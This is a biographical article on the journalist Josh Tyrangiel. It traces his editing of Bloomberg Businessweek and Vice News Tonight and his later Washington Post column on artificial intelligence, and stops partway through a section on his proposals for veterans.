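# Josh Tyrangiel: from magazine editor to writer on artificial intelligence

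## Editor at Time and Bloomberg Businessweek, 1999 to 2015

Josh Tyrangiel (born 1972) is an American journalist who edited magazines and television news before he became a writer on artificial intelligence. He worked at Time from 1999 to 2009 and edited Bloomberg Businessweek from 2009 to 2015. He then went to Vice, where he created Vice News Tonight in 2016. In 2023 he became The Washington Post's first columnist devoted to artificial intelligence. He joined The Atlantic as a staff writer in 2025 and published a book, *AI for Good*, in May 2026.

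### From music critic to Time.com

After earning degrees at the University of Pennsylvania and Yale, Tyrangiel worked at the music magazines Vibe and Rolling Stone and produced news at MTV. His work there included "Choose or Lose", a campaign that encouraged young people to register to vote, according to Advertising Week's 2015 official biography, *Josh Tyrangiel*. Time hired him in 1999 as a staff writer and music critic, and he later served as its London correspondent and national editor.

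In 2006 Tyrangiel became managing editor of Time.com, and by 2009 he was also deputy managing editor of the magazine, under Richard Stengel. He was never managing editor of the magazine itself, which at Time was the top job, equivalent to editor-in-chief at most magazines. He later told Alexandra Ilyashov, in *The Total Package(r)*, an interview for the fashion publication The Daily Front Row, that before Bloomberg he had only ever been a number two.

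Nearly every account of Tyrangiel cites the growth in Time.com's annual page views, from 400 million in 2006 to 1.8 billion in 2009. Both numbers come from Bloomberg's announcement of his hiring, which Talking Biz News relayed in *Tyrangiel named BW editor* (2009). Bloomberg had good reason to make its new editor look good, and the 2009 figure was an estimate made with six weeks of the year left. Page views also measure pages loaded rather than people reading. Even so, the growth was large, and the Magazine Publishers Association had named Time.com the best magazine website two years in a row.

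Mediaite's *Non-Business Journalist To Helm New BusinessWeek* quoted at length from BusinessWeek's own story on Tyrangiel's appointment as its next editor. According to BusinessWeek's sources, the chief executive of Time Warner, the parent company of Time's publisher, Time Inc., had tried to move him to CNN.com. John Huey, the editor-in-chief of Time Inc., persuaded him to stay with the prospect of one day succeeding Stengel.

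### Why Bloomberg bought BusinessWeek, and why it chose him

Bloomberg L.P. makes most of its money from terminals, the computers that supply financial data and news to traders and bankers. In 2009 it had about 300,000 terminal subscribers, but these typically didn't include the chief executives, finance chiefs and government officials whose decisions make much of the news that moves markets. Bloomberg's president, Daniel Doctoroff, said the company was buying the magazine to reach those people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bloomberg to buy magazine*. Norman Pearlstine, the company's chief content officer, also expected the magazine's journalism to make the terminal more valuable to existing subscribers.

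The magazine was cheap because it was failing. Bloomberg offered between $2 million and $5 million and took on the liabilities of a title that was on course to lose about $40 million that year. In a Reuters report published by TradeArabia as *Bloomberg to buy BusinessWeek* (2009), Pearlstine said there was no hurry to make a profit. Jon Friedman of MarketWatch, quoted in The Week's *Why Bloomberg bought BusinessWeek*, thought the deal made no sense for Bloomberg. The magazine never covered its costs under Tyrangiel, and the case for owning it always rested on what it did for the rest of the company.

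Bloomberg announced Tyrangiel's appointment on 17 November 2009, two weeks before the sale closed. He was 37 and had never been a business journalist. Pearlstine said he chose him for his leadership at Time and his understanding of how print and online publications could work together. BusinessWeek's own story added that Bloomberg wanted readers beyond Wall Street and an editor who had shown he could reach them. Trade reporters treated the choice as a surprise, but Pearlstine had watched Tyrangiel for ten years and had been editor-in-chief of Time Inc. while he rose there. TheWrap's *Time Editor Tapped for BusinessWeek* noted that Jim Kelly, a former editor of Time and Tyrangiel's former boss, was advising Pearlstine.

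Tyrangiel was open about his inexperience. "I need help," he said in his first interview, which appears in Talking Biz News' *A brief chat with new BW editor* (2009), and he wanted the staff to be the experts on their own subjects. The staff had mixed feelings. In Talking Biz News' *BW staffers warily optimistic about new editor Tyrangiel* (2009), one liked the idea of a "non-geek" as a counterweight to Matthew Winkler, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, while an editor reported a general feeling that Pearlstine would make any important decision. Some joked about wearing leather to work, but most were more worried about keeping their jobs, with good reason, since Bloomberg was about to cut a quarter of the staff.

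The Columbia Journalism Review's *Tyrangiel Takes Over at BusinessWeek* (2009) treated his inexperience in business journalism as an advantage. It argued that the business press was too narrow and too attentive to investors' short-term interests, and that someone without training in its habits was more likely to notice. Tyrangiel did offset his inexperience by bringing in Eric Pooley, a former managing editor of Fortune, as his deputy. But he also saw a role for an editor without expertise, telling Women's Wear Daily that his actual job was "to be the proxy for the reader," a remark excerpted in Talking Biz News' *Bloomberg Businessweek and its boy wonder editor* (2011).

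### The 2010 redesign

The new magazine reached newsstands as Bloomberg Businessweek on 23 April 2010. Tyrangiel had started by writing a 5,000-word manifesto on what the magazine should be. He sent it to two people, including Richard Turley, the art editor of The Guardian's G2 section in London. Turley became creative director, and the two men sat across from each other. Writers and text editors sat among designers and photo editors. Tyrangiel told Ilyashov that this let a designer object to a 4,000-word story before anyone had written it and propose a graphic instead.

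Five sections made up most of the issue: global economics, companies, politics and policy, technology, and markets and finance. In *BusinessWeek introduces redesigned magazine; Editor Tyrangiel talks change* (2010), Tyrangiel challenged Talking Biz News to find a business story that would not fit one of them. Every story had a "bottom line", a sentence stating its takeaway. The first redesigned issue had twice as many words as the issue before it and 20 percent more editorial pages. The Wall Street Journal, excerpted in Talking Biz News' *BusinessWeek will have more pages, focus on specific topics* (2010), reported that the magazine guaranteed at least 66 news pages, up from about 55, and that the sections often contained re-edited Bloomberg stories. The magazine could print so much more with far fewer staff because it drew on a news service with, by Tyrangiel's count, 1,700 reporters.

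The extra pages followed from a view of print that Tyrangiel had formed while running a website, which he explained to Samir Husni (2010) in *Josh Tyrangiel, Editor of the New Bloomberg Businessweek*. He said people graze on news online during the working day, mostly between 11 and 2, at their desks and over lunch, while a person who opens a magazine has decided to shut everything else out. He thought magazines had stopped giving readers their money's worth because they copied the web's short items while using thinner paper and raising prices. In his view, they should give readers more to read, and longer articles.

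Designers were unimpressed with the result at first. Early critics online found it "too gridded", according to the graphic design magazine Eye (2011). The Society of Publication Designers recalled in SPD's *Bloomberg Businessweek* (2010) that the first response had been underwhelming, but by that November it was praising stunning covers and pages that rivalled New York magazine's. Some older readers left. A former correspondent commented beneath Husni's interview that he had cancelled his subscription because he had to reach page 41 of a recent issue to find a full-page story from outside America.

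### What the numbers showed

Dylan Byers of Adweek gave the fullest early account of the magazine's results, which Jim Romenesko (2011) summarised for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. Advertising pages rose 21 percent in the first seven months of 2011 from a year earlier, and subscriptions rose 12 percent. Annual losses fell from $63 million at the time of the purchase to between $20 million and $30 million. But newsstand sales fell 34 percent in the first half of 2011, and Byers judged that the magazine was still not a must-read for most people.

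Not all of these results can be credited to Tyrangiel's editing, since some of the saving came from the staff cuts. The advertising comparison also starts from a low base. BusinessWeek had lost 29 percent of its ad pages in a single year before the takeover, according to *Tyrangiel named new editor of BusinessWeek*, an Associated Press report in The Royal Gazette. The magazine also missed its goal of breaking even in two years, which its president, Paul Bascobert, had set out at the relaunch in Adweek's *Bloomberg Businessweek Gets Makeover*. In 2014 it was still losing about $30 million a year. Tyrangiel told Byers that in some cases he "woke up on third base", acknowledging the help he had from a rich owner.

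Newsstand sales are the most awkward figure for Tyrangiel, whose covers drew so much attention, though subscribers mattered more to the magazine than newsstand buyers. By 2014 circulation was 989,000, up 8 percent, and individually paid subscriptions had grown by more than 40 percent, according to Sarah Chaney, then a journalism student, who wrote a history of the takeover for a business journalists' society. Paul Barrett, a senior writer at the magazine, told her he had heard Michael Bloomberg, the company's founder, say in meetings that the magazine helped to sell terminals. If that was right, the magazine was worth more to the company than its losses suggest, but there are no published figures to check the claim against.

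In 2012 Bloomberg Businessweek won the National Magazine Award for general excellence among general-interest titles, and Advertising Age named Tyrangiel editor of the year. But Joseph Weber, BusinessWeek's former chief of correspondents, told Chaney that although the big cover stories were as good as anything in the old days, much of the weekly material did not interest him and read like wire copy.

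### Four issues

The cover of 6 February 2012, for a story on the merger of United and Continental, showed two airliners mating in mid-air above the words "Let's Get It On". According to Digiday's *5 awesome Richard Turley Businessweek covers*, Tyrangiel described the image as a tribute to Marvin Gaye, the *Airplane!* films and a 1990s Economist cover that made the same joke with camels. The Businessweek cover won a prize in the American Society of Magazine Editors' cover contest. Weber called some of the sexually suggestive covers an embarrassment. Tyrangiel told Ilyashov that the airliner cover was his favourite so far, and that he wanted the magazine to have in-jokes and references that some readers might miss.

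In December 2012, Tyrangiel interviewed Tim Cook, who had succeeded Steve Jobs as chief executive of Apple the year before. The two-hour conversation filled 13 pages and included the news that Apple would make some of its Macs in the United States. Tyrangiel told Poynter (2012) by email that the magazine had pitched a long conversation many months earlier, that Apple placed no restrictions on it, and that he spent a few hours wording his questions. He tried to cover as much as possible and conceded that the interview perhaps lost some depth as a result. He called Apple "a real pleasure to work with" and credited Cook for any ease between them.

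The worst misjudgement of his editorship was a February 2013 cover showing a house full of black and Hispanic figures grabbing at cash. It illustrated Susan Berfield's report from Phoenix on the return of risky behaviour to the housing market, although the report did not discuss minorities in particular. Ryan Chittum of the Columbia Journalism Review, usually an admirer, wrote that the exaggerated features recalled race cartoons of the early twentieth century. His larger objection was that the cover played into a popular political story that blamed minority borrowers for the 2008 crash, when predatory lenders had disproportionately targeted those borrowers before it.

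Tyrangiel issued a statement, which Chris Roush's *Bloomberg Businessweek apologizes for cover* (2013) reproduced from Politico. He said that the illustration had drawn "strong reactions, which we regret", that the magazine had not meant to incite or offend, and that given another chance "we'd do it differently." He expressed regret for the reactions and conceded a mistake only in the last clause. In *Bloomberg Businessweek's Racist Cover Dismisses Housing Discrimination Against Communities of Color*, the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the emphasis on intention. The magazine also released a comment from the artist, Andres Guzman, a Peruvian who said he had drawn the kind of families he knew. In CJR's *More on that BusinessWeek cover* (2013), Chittum accepted that nobody had acted in bad faith but blamed the editors, a whole chain of whom had looked at the picture and missed the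 problem. The magazine relied on colleagues to challenge one another's ideas, but this had not stopped the cover. The National Association of Black Journalists attributed the failure to a lack of diversity among magazine managers.

The fourth issue is closest to Tyrangiel's later subject. On 11 June 2015 Bloomberg Businessweek published "What Is Code?", a 38,000-word essay by the programmer and writer Paul Ford. It was the first single story to fill the whole magazine. According to Vice's *What Is 'What Is Code?'*, it began as a personal request from Tyrangiel, who wanted someone to explain what made modern technology work, partly for the benefit of Bloomberg's own staff. He told Vice that people could no longer leave the matter to others now that software was in their pockets and homes.

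Ford told WNYC Studios' *Behind the Code Curtain* that he handed in 6,000 words and expected cuts, but the editors kept asking for more. When they called to say the essay would fill the entire issue, he hid under a blanket. The essay is written for an imagined vice president who must oversee an expensive rebuild of the company website and does not understand what the programmers are saying. The online version had a working circuit diagram, a cartoon robot that scolded readers for scrolling too fast, and a certificate for those who finished.

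Tyrangiel described the editing decisions in HuffPost's *Behind The Scenes Of Bloomberg Businessweek's Epic Explanation Of Code*. The team considered making readers solve coding problems before they could continue, but decided this was too high a barrier. They also argued over whether to print any code, since some people would see it and give up. He kept it in and compared it to the Russian names in *The Brothers Karamazov*, which readers don't have to take in one by one to know where the story is set. He said the aim was to convey a mindset, much more than to teach anyone to program.

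His introduction to the issue was much blunter. "The world belongs to people who code," he wrote, in a passage that appears in the Online Journalism Awards' *What Is Code?*, and he added that those who did not understand would be left behind. He also promised, in a sales pitch nobody could check, that a few hours' reading would add decades to a career.

The essay was the second most-read story on Bloomberg's website in 2015, and programmers sent in corrections to its code. Slate's *Bloomberg Businessweek's 38,000-Word Piece on Code* (2015) admired Ford's prose but doubted that anyone except his editor had been asking the question, and argued that a person who wanted to understand code would learn more by writing a few lines of it. That criticism is fair to the essay's title, which promises an answer, but less fair to the project, which was for people who would never write code but had to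 make decisions about it. Tyrangiel had been one of those people, and he had commissioned the essay because he did not understand code himself.

### Chief content officer, and the departure

In 2013 Justin Smith, the new chief executive of Bloomberg Media, asked Tyrangiel to step away from Businessweek until the end of the year to work on strategy, especially for television, according to a memo quoted in Adweek's *Josh Tyrangiel Taking Temporary Break from Businessweek*. In August 2014 Bloomberg made him chief content officer, in charge of content across its consumer media. He also remained editor of the magazine.

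In this position, he persuaded the company to pay the political journalists Mark Halperin and John Heilemann seven-figure salaries to anchor a television programme, according to an NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH. He also hired Joshua Topolsky from the technology site The Verge to run the digital operation, and the company chose the British executive Claudia Milne to run Bloomberg TV. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, agreed to these decisions, then returned as chief executive in late 2014.

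Tyrangiel announced his resignation on 1 October 2015, and his last day was 2 October. His deputy, Ellen Pollock, succeeded him as editor. He said it was time for the magazine to succeed under a new leader and for him to have "a fresh challenge". In his farewell memo, which Talking Biz News published, he thanked Michael Bloomberg first, for trusting "a relatively green editor", and did not mention any disagreement.

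NPR gave a different account, in which Michael Bloomberg took a closer interest in running the company and grew frustrated with hires he had approved. Topolsky left in less than a year, and the head of radio replaced Milne. Bloomberg wanted the newsroom to concentrate on finance, economics and the terminal business, and Tyrangiel, whom he had once consulted and favoured, now found his decisions reversed. Much of the account comes from three senior figures at Bloomberg News, who spoke anonymously because company rules restricted public comment. However, the departures of Topolsky and Milne are on record and are consistent with it.

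John Micklethwait, who had arrived from The Economist as editor-in-chief, supported Tyrangiel's version. In a memo that appears in Poynter's *Ellen Pollock to lead Bloomberg Businessweek, Josh Tyrangiel leaving* (2015), he wrote that Tyrangiel had told him "right from the beginning" that he was a restless soul who would move on within a year or so. But that beginning came after Michael Bloomberg's return, so the remark doesn't show whether the return had made Tyrangiel restless. The memo also says that a colleague would temporarily take over his duties, which it lists as magazines, long-form editing and the investigative unit. Tyrangiel's official biography that year said he was responsible for all of Bloomberg's editorial work, including television and the website. Either the memo was incomplete or the job had already shrunk, and the latter would fit NPR's account. Tyrangiel left without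 naming his next employer, which was Vice.

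## Vice News Tonight and documentary films, 2015 to 2023

### What Vice was, and what HBO wanted from it

Vice started in Canada in the 1990s as a magazine with a rough, macho style. Shane Smith, one of its founders, turned it into a video company with a large young audience on YouTube and a weekly documentary series on the American subscription channel HBO. Vice was known for stunts, such as taking the basketball player Dennis Rodman to North Korea, and Fortune (2013) repeated a description of its news as "More 'Jackass' than journalism", after the MTV show about painful pranks. But it also did dangerous foreign reporting. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2014), the company described having people embedded with the Taliban and freeing a kidnapped filmmaker in Ukraine.

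In March 2015 Vice announced a half-hour newscast for HBO, to run every weeknight, 48 weeks a year, according to Fortune (2016). It was HBO's first daily programme, and the multi-year deal was worth at least $100 million, according to *'Vice News Tonight' Seeks To Reinvent TV News For Millennials* (David Folkenflik, NPR, 2017). HBO wanted the newscast to draw young people to its streaming services, and neither company expected to worry about ratings at first.

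Less than two weeks after his last day at Bloomberg, Tyrangiel had agreed to run the programme. *Bloomberg's Tyrangiel joins Vice* (Chris Roush, 2015) gave his title as "executive vice president content, news" and reported that he had told the New York Post that big-name interviews would be one of his priorities. Press reports called him an executive vice president in every year from 2015 to 2019, including on the day Vice announced his departure, so the title of senior vice president given in some profiles doesn't fit any part of his time there. He was responsible for all of the company's news, which also included a website and, according to his own later biography for Hope Global Forums, the weekly HBO series.

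### A newscast for people who already knew the news

Tyrangiel told Folkenflik that he began by warning Smith that nobody would need a nightly newscast. People already had more information than they could handle, so the job was to make them want one. As at Businessweek, he assumed his audience had already seen the headlines, so he could skip the summary of events and spend the time on something else.

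On the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC, by contrast, an anchor at a desk read the day's main stories in order of importance and handed over to correspondents, with breaks for advertisements, many of them for medicines. The programmes looked old-fashioned but still drew between 6.5 and 8.2 million viewers a night, according to Poynter (2016).

Vice News Tonight premiered on 10 October 2016, two weeks late, because HBO and Vice wanted more time to get its creative features working. In *HBO and Vice's nightly newscast delayed 2 weeks*, David Bauder (2016) of the Associated Press described one of these features, a touch-screen function that let viewers on phones and tablets open the documents a reporter had obtained for a test story about government secrecy. HBO carried no advertisements, so episodes could vary in length with their material. Tyrangiel told Poynter that an episode might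 run from 20 to 30 minutes, and that on a slow day every extra moment gave the audience a reason to resent you.

The first episode ran for 25 minutes. An unseen woman read some quick headlines, and no single story led the programme. The presidential debate of the night before got the most time, but in the main report on it, a correspondent watched it with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck at his ranch in Idaho. A prisoner in the South talked over a contraband phone about a strike, and illustrations and captions described a British ban on Apple watches in government meetings. Huddle's *Vice Debuts its Nightly Newscast on HBO* (2016), an Associated Press report, pointed out that a piece linking Hurricane Matthew to climate change left out details of the flooding still going on in North Carolina.

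Tyrangiel objected to anchors because viewers know they haven't written most of what they read or reported the stories they introduce. That is true of anchors, but also of unseen narrators. He answered that the people who voiced the programme had other jobs on the staff. He also thought careful hair and make-up distanced correspondents from the audience, so he did without it for those in the field.

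He was less consistent about who that audience was. He told Poynter it was "anybody who wants to watch", but he told Bauder that Vice was trying to reach a generation that had never got into the habit of watching the evening news. The summary of his October 2016 interview with the technology site Recode, *Behind the scenes of 'Vice News Tonight'*, gives the goal as getting millennials to watch, which Tyrangiel thought possible if the programme added value to their lives. He did not think this meant giving them only stories about themselves. He told Folkenflik that nobody wants to be patronised, and that the previous night's programme had led with the Philippines.

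In CJR's *Vice News Tonight is the newscast we want* (2016), David Uberti reviewed the show's first week. He liked it, calling it "a tasty supplement" to other news, but found that the stories often had no new information or analysis. Most lasted five minutes or less, though Tyrangiel had told Poynter that a story could have six, eight or ten minutes if it needed them. Uberti also thought a profile of the far-right writer Milo Yiannopoulos made him look funny and charismatic, despite its many examples of his unpleasantness.

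At a conference in September 2018, Tyrangiel put more weight on reporting than on presentation. He said cable news filled its hours with people talking in studios, which left viewers up to date but unmoved. His remark "If you don't shove the audience, they'll fall asleep" became the title of a piece in The Bridge. He complained mildly that his young staff tended to look for moral clarity and wanted to sort the world into good and bad, while his own bias was towards complexity. He believed the world was full of rational actors and that a journalist's job was to understand their reasons. He also thought enough research before filming could keep a story from becoming advocacy.

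### Charlottesville

In August 2017 white nationalists gathered in Charlottesville, Virginia, for the Unite the Right rally. They marched with torches on Friday night, chanting "Jews will not replace us". The next day one of them drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer and injuring at least 19 other people.

Vice News Tonight went to the rally because a production assistant just out of college had suggested it. Elle Reeve, the correspondent, had been covering the far right for a year and a half, and everyone she called knew about the rally. Even so, she told Nieman Storyboard, the plan was a three-minute piece, and her boss warned her that it might never run. She went with a producer, two camera operators, a sound recordist and the assistant. Their gas masks, helmets and flak jackets got lost at LaGuardia Airport.

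Reeve had arranged an interview with Christopher Cantwell, one of the organisers, before the march. He found her questions substantive and let the crew follow him. During the rally she lost both him and her camera operators, then found him blinded by mace as his allies led him back to the protest. She followed, and her producer and sound recordist filmed the scene on an iPhone. Later the crew climbed into a van full of angry white nationalists who were arguing about whether to throw them out. The mood calmed after Reeve recognised a man from The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, and asked him what he did there.

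The crew were on the corner when the car hit the crowd, and they filmed the injured and the attempts to revive Heyer. The editors used clips from social media, with small credits, to show the impact. On Sunday the producer flew back to New York to start editing, while Reeve drove to a hotel in North Carolina where Cantwell had gone to avoid arrest. He told her that Heyer's death was justified.

"Charlottesville: Race and Terror" aired on Monday 14 August, filling the whole episode, and had no narrator. President Trump's response played over a black screen, which Reeve thought made people listen to the words. HBO let Vice put the full 22 minutes online for free, and by Thursday it had more than 36 million views on television and online, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. The Hillman Foundation's *HBO's VICE News Tonight wins September Sidney for Charlottesville* put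 the total at over 50 million. These figures count plays, not people who watched to the end, but HBO's nightly audience was only about half a million.

Nearly all critics praised the episode. CJR called it "an excellent, chilling piece of work", and Slate, as quoted by Nieman Reports, called it "an argument for not looking away". Reeve's interviewer at Nieman Storyboard, however, asked whether she should have argued more with Cantwell. Reeve said he was smirking and wanted to provoke her, so she didn't react and tried to get him to explain what he believed. Her friends had kept telling her that people like him didn't really mean what they said, and she wanted to show that they did.

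Tyrangiel took a similar view, telling The Bridge that the white nationalists "hung themselves" on camera. But letting such people speak discredits them only with viewers who are repelled by what they hear, and nobody knew the views of the many millions who watched the film. The film did also show the people the rally had hurt, a safeguard the Yiannopoulos profile lacked.

Reeve described decisions that she, her producers and the Washington bureau made, so Tyrangiel probably had little to do with the filming. He contributed by running a newsroom that had let her follow the subject for months when few others took it seriously. The programme dropped its usual format for a night, and the film succeeded as a single documentary that anyone could watch for free.

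### Counting the awards

Tyrangiel's speakers' agency lists eleven Emmys and one Peabody, twelve awards in all. His biographies, including one for a Bloomberg CityLab conference, call him "12-time Emmy and Peabody Award-winning", which most readers would take to mean twelve Emmys plus a Peabody.

Tyrangiel is credited with a share of ten news Emmys from 2017 to 2020. The National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences (NATAS) gives the awards, and its *The National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences Announces Winners* (2017) lists him for "Retaking Mosul". The academy's 2018 list names him for two awards, both for Charlottesville. TV Guide's *Josh Tyrangiel Biography* credits him with four in 2019. NATAS's *Winners in Television News Programming for the 41st Annual News & Documentary* (2020) lists him for three more, two for reports on the Islamic State and one for an investigation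 of the disappearance of Muslims in China.

The agency's figure is higher because it includes two 2018 awards for camera work and editing, which went to the people who did that work, although it leaves out one of his from 2020. The programme won at least 14 Emmys over the four years, counting the five that TVWeek's *Former HBO Program Scores Big at News and Documentary Emmys* (2019) reported for 2019. Peabody Awards' *News, Radio/Podcast, & Public Service Winners Named* lists Charlottesville among the 2017 news winners, as an award to the programme. Tyrangiel therefore shared ten Emmys and led the programme that won a Peabody.

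### Cancellation

On 10 June 2019 HBO said it would not renew Vice News Tonight when its contract ended that September. In its public statement, HBO gave no reason and praised "a terrific seven years" with Vice. But HBO executives were disappointed that the programme had not broken more distinctive news or attracted enough young people, according to Inquirer News' *HBO ending its nightly newscast produced by Vice Media* (2019), an Associated Press report.

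Nancy Dubuc had replaced Smith as Vice's chief executive after reports of widespread sexual harassment at the company. In an email to staff, she suggested another cause for the cancellation, AT&T's takeover of HBO's parent, Time Warner, according to WTOP's *HBO cancels 'Vice News Tonight,' severing relationship with Vice Media* (2019). She also played down the loss, calling the newscast "one show on one platform with limited U.S. distribution" in a memo quoted in Talking Points Memo's *HBO Cancels 'Vice News Tonight'*.

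Both explanations are plausible, since new owners often change programming, but the audience figures support HBO's. The newscast had just over 500,000 viewers an episode in March 2017 and roughly half a million in June 2019, so even the Charlottesville episode had brought no lasting growth. By then HBO was also showing news programmes from Axios, whose interview with Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, had attracted a lot of attention. Tyrangiel had promised big-name interviews of that kind in 2015. Dubuc was right about distribution, though, since nearly all the viewers of Vice's most successful episode had watched it outside HBO.

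Tyrangiel's departure became public the same day. He told staff that he had "loved every minute" and could use a break before thinking about what to do next, and he blamed nobody. HBO thanked him for creating a news show "from the ground up", according to the Los Angeles Times' *HBO axes another Vice program, 'Vice News Tonight'* (2019). Dubuc also announced that Jesse Angelo, formerly of the New York Post, would fill a new role overseeing news, television and digital. With his programme ending and a new executive over news, Tyrangiel would have had a much smaller job if he had stayed. Adweek reported that he would give up his position at the end of June and leave the company in September.

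### Backstory Partners and the films

Tyrangiel later made documentaries through his own production company, Backstory Partners. His speakers' agency says the company makes films for Netflix, HBO, Hulu and Apple TV+, but the only one the agency names as the company's work is a 2024 Oprah Winfrey programme on AI. His earlier films are credited to him personally, and some predate the company.

Tyrangiel had started making films while still at Bloomberg. FlickList, a film database, lists him as a producer of *Hank: 5 Years from the Brink* (2013), about Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. At Vice, he returned to the crisis as an executive producer of *Panic* (2018), made for HBO. After leaving Vice, he was an executive producer of *Lincoln's Dilemma* (2022), an Apple TV+ series about Abraham Lincoln and slavery, according to IMDb.

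*The Perfect Weapon*, which HBO showed in October 2020, is the film closest to his later subject, artificial intelligence. John Maggio, who had also made *Panic*, directed the film, which is based on a 2018 book by David Sanger, a national security correspondent at The New York Times. It is about cyberwarfare, in which states break into one another's computers to spy, steal or cause damage. Its cases include the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures and Russia's interference in the 2016 American election.

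Sanger argues that such weapons are cheap, hard to trace and easy to keep below the level that would start a war. Governments have therefore used them constantly, but have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. The United States is among the strongest attackers but is also badly exposed, because so much of its economy and public life runs on vulnerable networks. Sanger also thinks American secrecy about these weapons has made it harder to agree on limits to their use.

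The agency calls Tyrangiel an executive producer of *The Perfect Weapon*, while IMDb and FlickList list him as a producer. The difference may not matter much, since an executive producer of a documentary may have only arranged money or access. Under either title, he helped bring another journalist's reporting to the screen, and the film is better evidence of his interest in the subject in 2020 than of his views on it.

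## The Washington Post column on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

### The appointment

In 2023 Tyrangiel became a columnist for Post Opinions, the opinion section of The Washington Post, which operates separately from the newsroom. His column covered only artificial intelligence. Some accounts wrongly date the appointment to 2024. Pablo Torre, who hosted him on a podcast in spring 2024, wrote that he had got the job "last year". Aboard (2024), the software company behind the podcast Reqless, dated the column to "early 2023" in its notes for an October 2024 episode.

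David Shipley, the opinion section's editor, hired Tyrangiel. Jeff Bezos, the Post's owner, had recruited Shipley in 2022 from Bloomberg, where Tyrangiel had also worked. John Ellis, who interviewed Tyrangiel for News Items' *AI For Good* in May 2026, wrote that Shipley hired him shortly after taking over the section. Early 2023 fits that account and was just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shipley was enlarging the section to cover more subjects and reach more readers, according to Editor & Publisher's *Opinion section at The Washington Post expands its roster*.

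Tyrangiel's speakers' agency says he was the paper's first AI columnist. This is plausible because few newspapers had much reason to create such a job before ChatGPT.

### Why he turned to AI

Simon & Schuster, which published Tyrangiel's book *AI for Good*, traces his interest in AI to a late-night YouTube video of General Gustave Perna. Perna ran vaccine distribution for Operation Warp Speed, the US government's 2020–21 programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The publisher says that Perna's success depended on AI that could combine and standardise huge amounts of logistical data, but that the people who used it were the heroes.

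The publisher doesn't say when Tyrangiel watched the video. If he saw it before Shipley hired him, it may explain why he wanted the job; otherwise, it explains only what kind of column he decided to write. Ellis's version, in which Shipley hired Tyrangiel to "cover" AI and the book came out of that assignment, fits either order. A publisher also has good reason to open with a general on a screen late at night, since that is more dramatic than an editor filling a post. In any case, Tyrangiel was interested in software before he saw the video, having commissioned "What Is Code?" in 2015 and worked on a film about cyberwarfare in 2020.

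He came to AI as an outsider, as he had to business journalism. Aboard calls him the Post's "AI tourist" columnist in its notes, which suits an editor who once described his job as being the reader's proxy. Paul Ford, who wrote "What Is Code?", was one of the hosts of Reqless, so he and Tyrangiel were again discussing how to explain software to people who don't write it. The episode, "Explaining AI with Josh Tyrangiel", covered the industries he had seen experimenting with AI and how ordinary people felt about it.

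Torre introduced Tyrangiel as neither a technology executive nor a prophet of doom, and thought his optimism was unlike anything Torre had heard about AI before. By then Tyrangiel had written about subjects from the Defense Department to sport. "College Students Are Dropping Out in Droves. Two Sisters, and AI, Might Fix That" described the kind of practical use that later filled his book. "A New AI Predicts When We Die. It Says More About How We Live" moved from an alarming prediction to everyday life. In "Someday Soon, We'll Miss AI's Hallucinations", he found something to value in the false statements that language models present as fact, which most people regard as the models' worst fault. "A Mothra vs. Godzilla Battle Looms Over AI" took the monsters in its title from Japanese films.

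### "Let AI Remake the Whole U.S. Government"

His most ambitious column, "Let AI Remake the Whole U.S. Government (and Save the Country)", appeared in March 2024. He defended it on 12 March in an interview with Walter Isaacson for the PBS programme Amanpour and Company. Isaacson had been the editor of Time when it hired Tyrangiel in 1999. He was friendly but raised several of the obvious objections.

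Operation Warp Speed was the main example. As Tyrangiel told it, Perna arrived in Washington with no plan, no money and three colonels. He had to coordinate drug makers, truckers, health-care providers and agencies in every state, all of which kept their own data. A shortage of something as ordinary as plastic for vaccine vials could hold up everything else, so Perna had to know how much plastic the country was producing. AI-driven software took in data from thousands of sources, cleaned it and presented it in an app that people could use to make decisions. Tyrangiel wanted to do the same for "entire government functions".

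He called Perna's appointment "the entire reason" that vaccines could reach all 50 states at once, which gives one general and his software too much credit. Scientists had to develop the vaccines, and companies had to manufacture them. Warp Speed also had a single urgent goal that nearly everyone in government understood, whereas a tax or benefits agency has many goals, and politicians disagree about most of them.

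The example also involved an earlier kind of AI. Isaacson pointed out that large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, had arrived since Warp Speed, and asked what they would add. Tyrangiel said they could give the public a way to talk to government at any hour and in any language. He accepted that some hallucinate, but thought them "perfect" for questions about taxes or food stamps, where the rules are already set out as structured data. That is too confident, because although orderly rules make an answer easier to check, a model can still misstate a rule, and someone who relies on the answer could lose a benefit or underpay their tax.

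Tyrangiel answered such worries by saying that people make mistakes too. He said that 44 percent of human decisions on eligibility for food stamps were wrong, leaving some people hungry and giving others benefits they did not deserve. Isaacson asked whether AI therefore needed to be only much better than people, not perfect. Tyrangiel agreed and said the status quo was "not worth defending".

The principle is sound, but Tyrangiel did not tell Isaacson which errors he was counting in the 44 percent figure. The Agriculture Department, which oversees food stamps, measures errors in the amounts that states pay separately from errors in refusing, suspending or ending benefits. The second measure includes procedural mistakes, such as a faulty notice, so a case can count as an error even if the applicant did not qualify. Without knowing which errors he meant, we cannot treat 44 percent as the share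 of all applicants who get the wrong result, or as the error rate that an AI system would have to beat.

He was also inconsistent about whether humans or AI would make the decisions. On food stamps, he said that AI would organise the information "so that humans can make better decisions", an arrangement known as a human in the loop. But when Isaacson asked whether people would accept a machine's judgement on what they were owed, he said they would "for sure", and that this was a couple of years from happening everywhere. For example, he predicted that within three years the big tax-preparation services would do everyone's returns with AI. He thought the government might as well provide one central system and save people the cost of private ones. He did not discuss appeals, although it is much less clear who answers for a refusal made by software than for one made by a clerk who uses software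 to find a file.

### Veterans

The boldest proposal was to halve veteran suicides, then about 18 a day, within one year. Tyrangiel cited work by the investigative newsroom ProPublica on reports from the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, which showed that staff frequently misdiagnosed or ignored signs of mental distress. He blamed the complexity of the system, in which much of the work was still manual, some digital tools did not function, and staff lost track of who had which condition.

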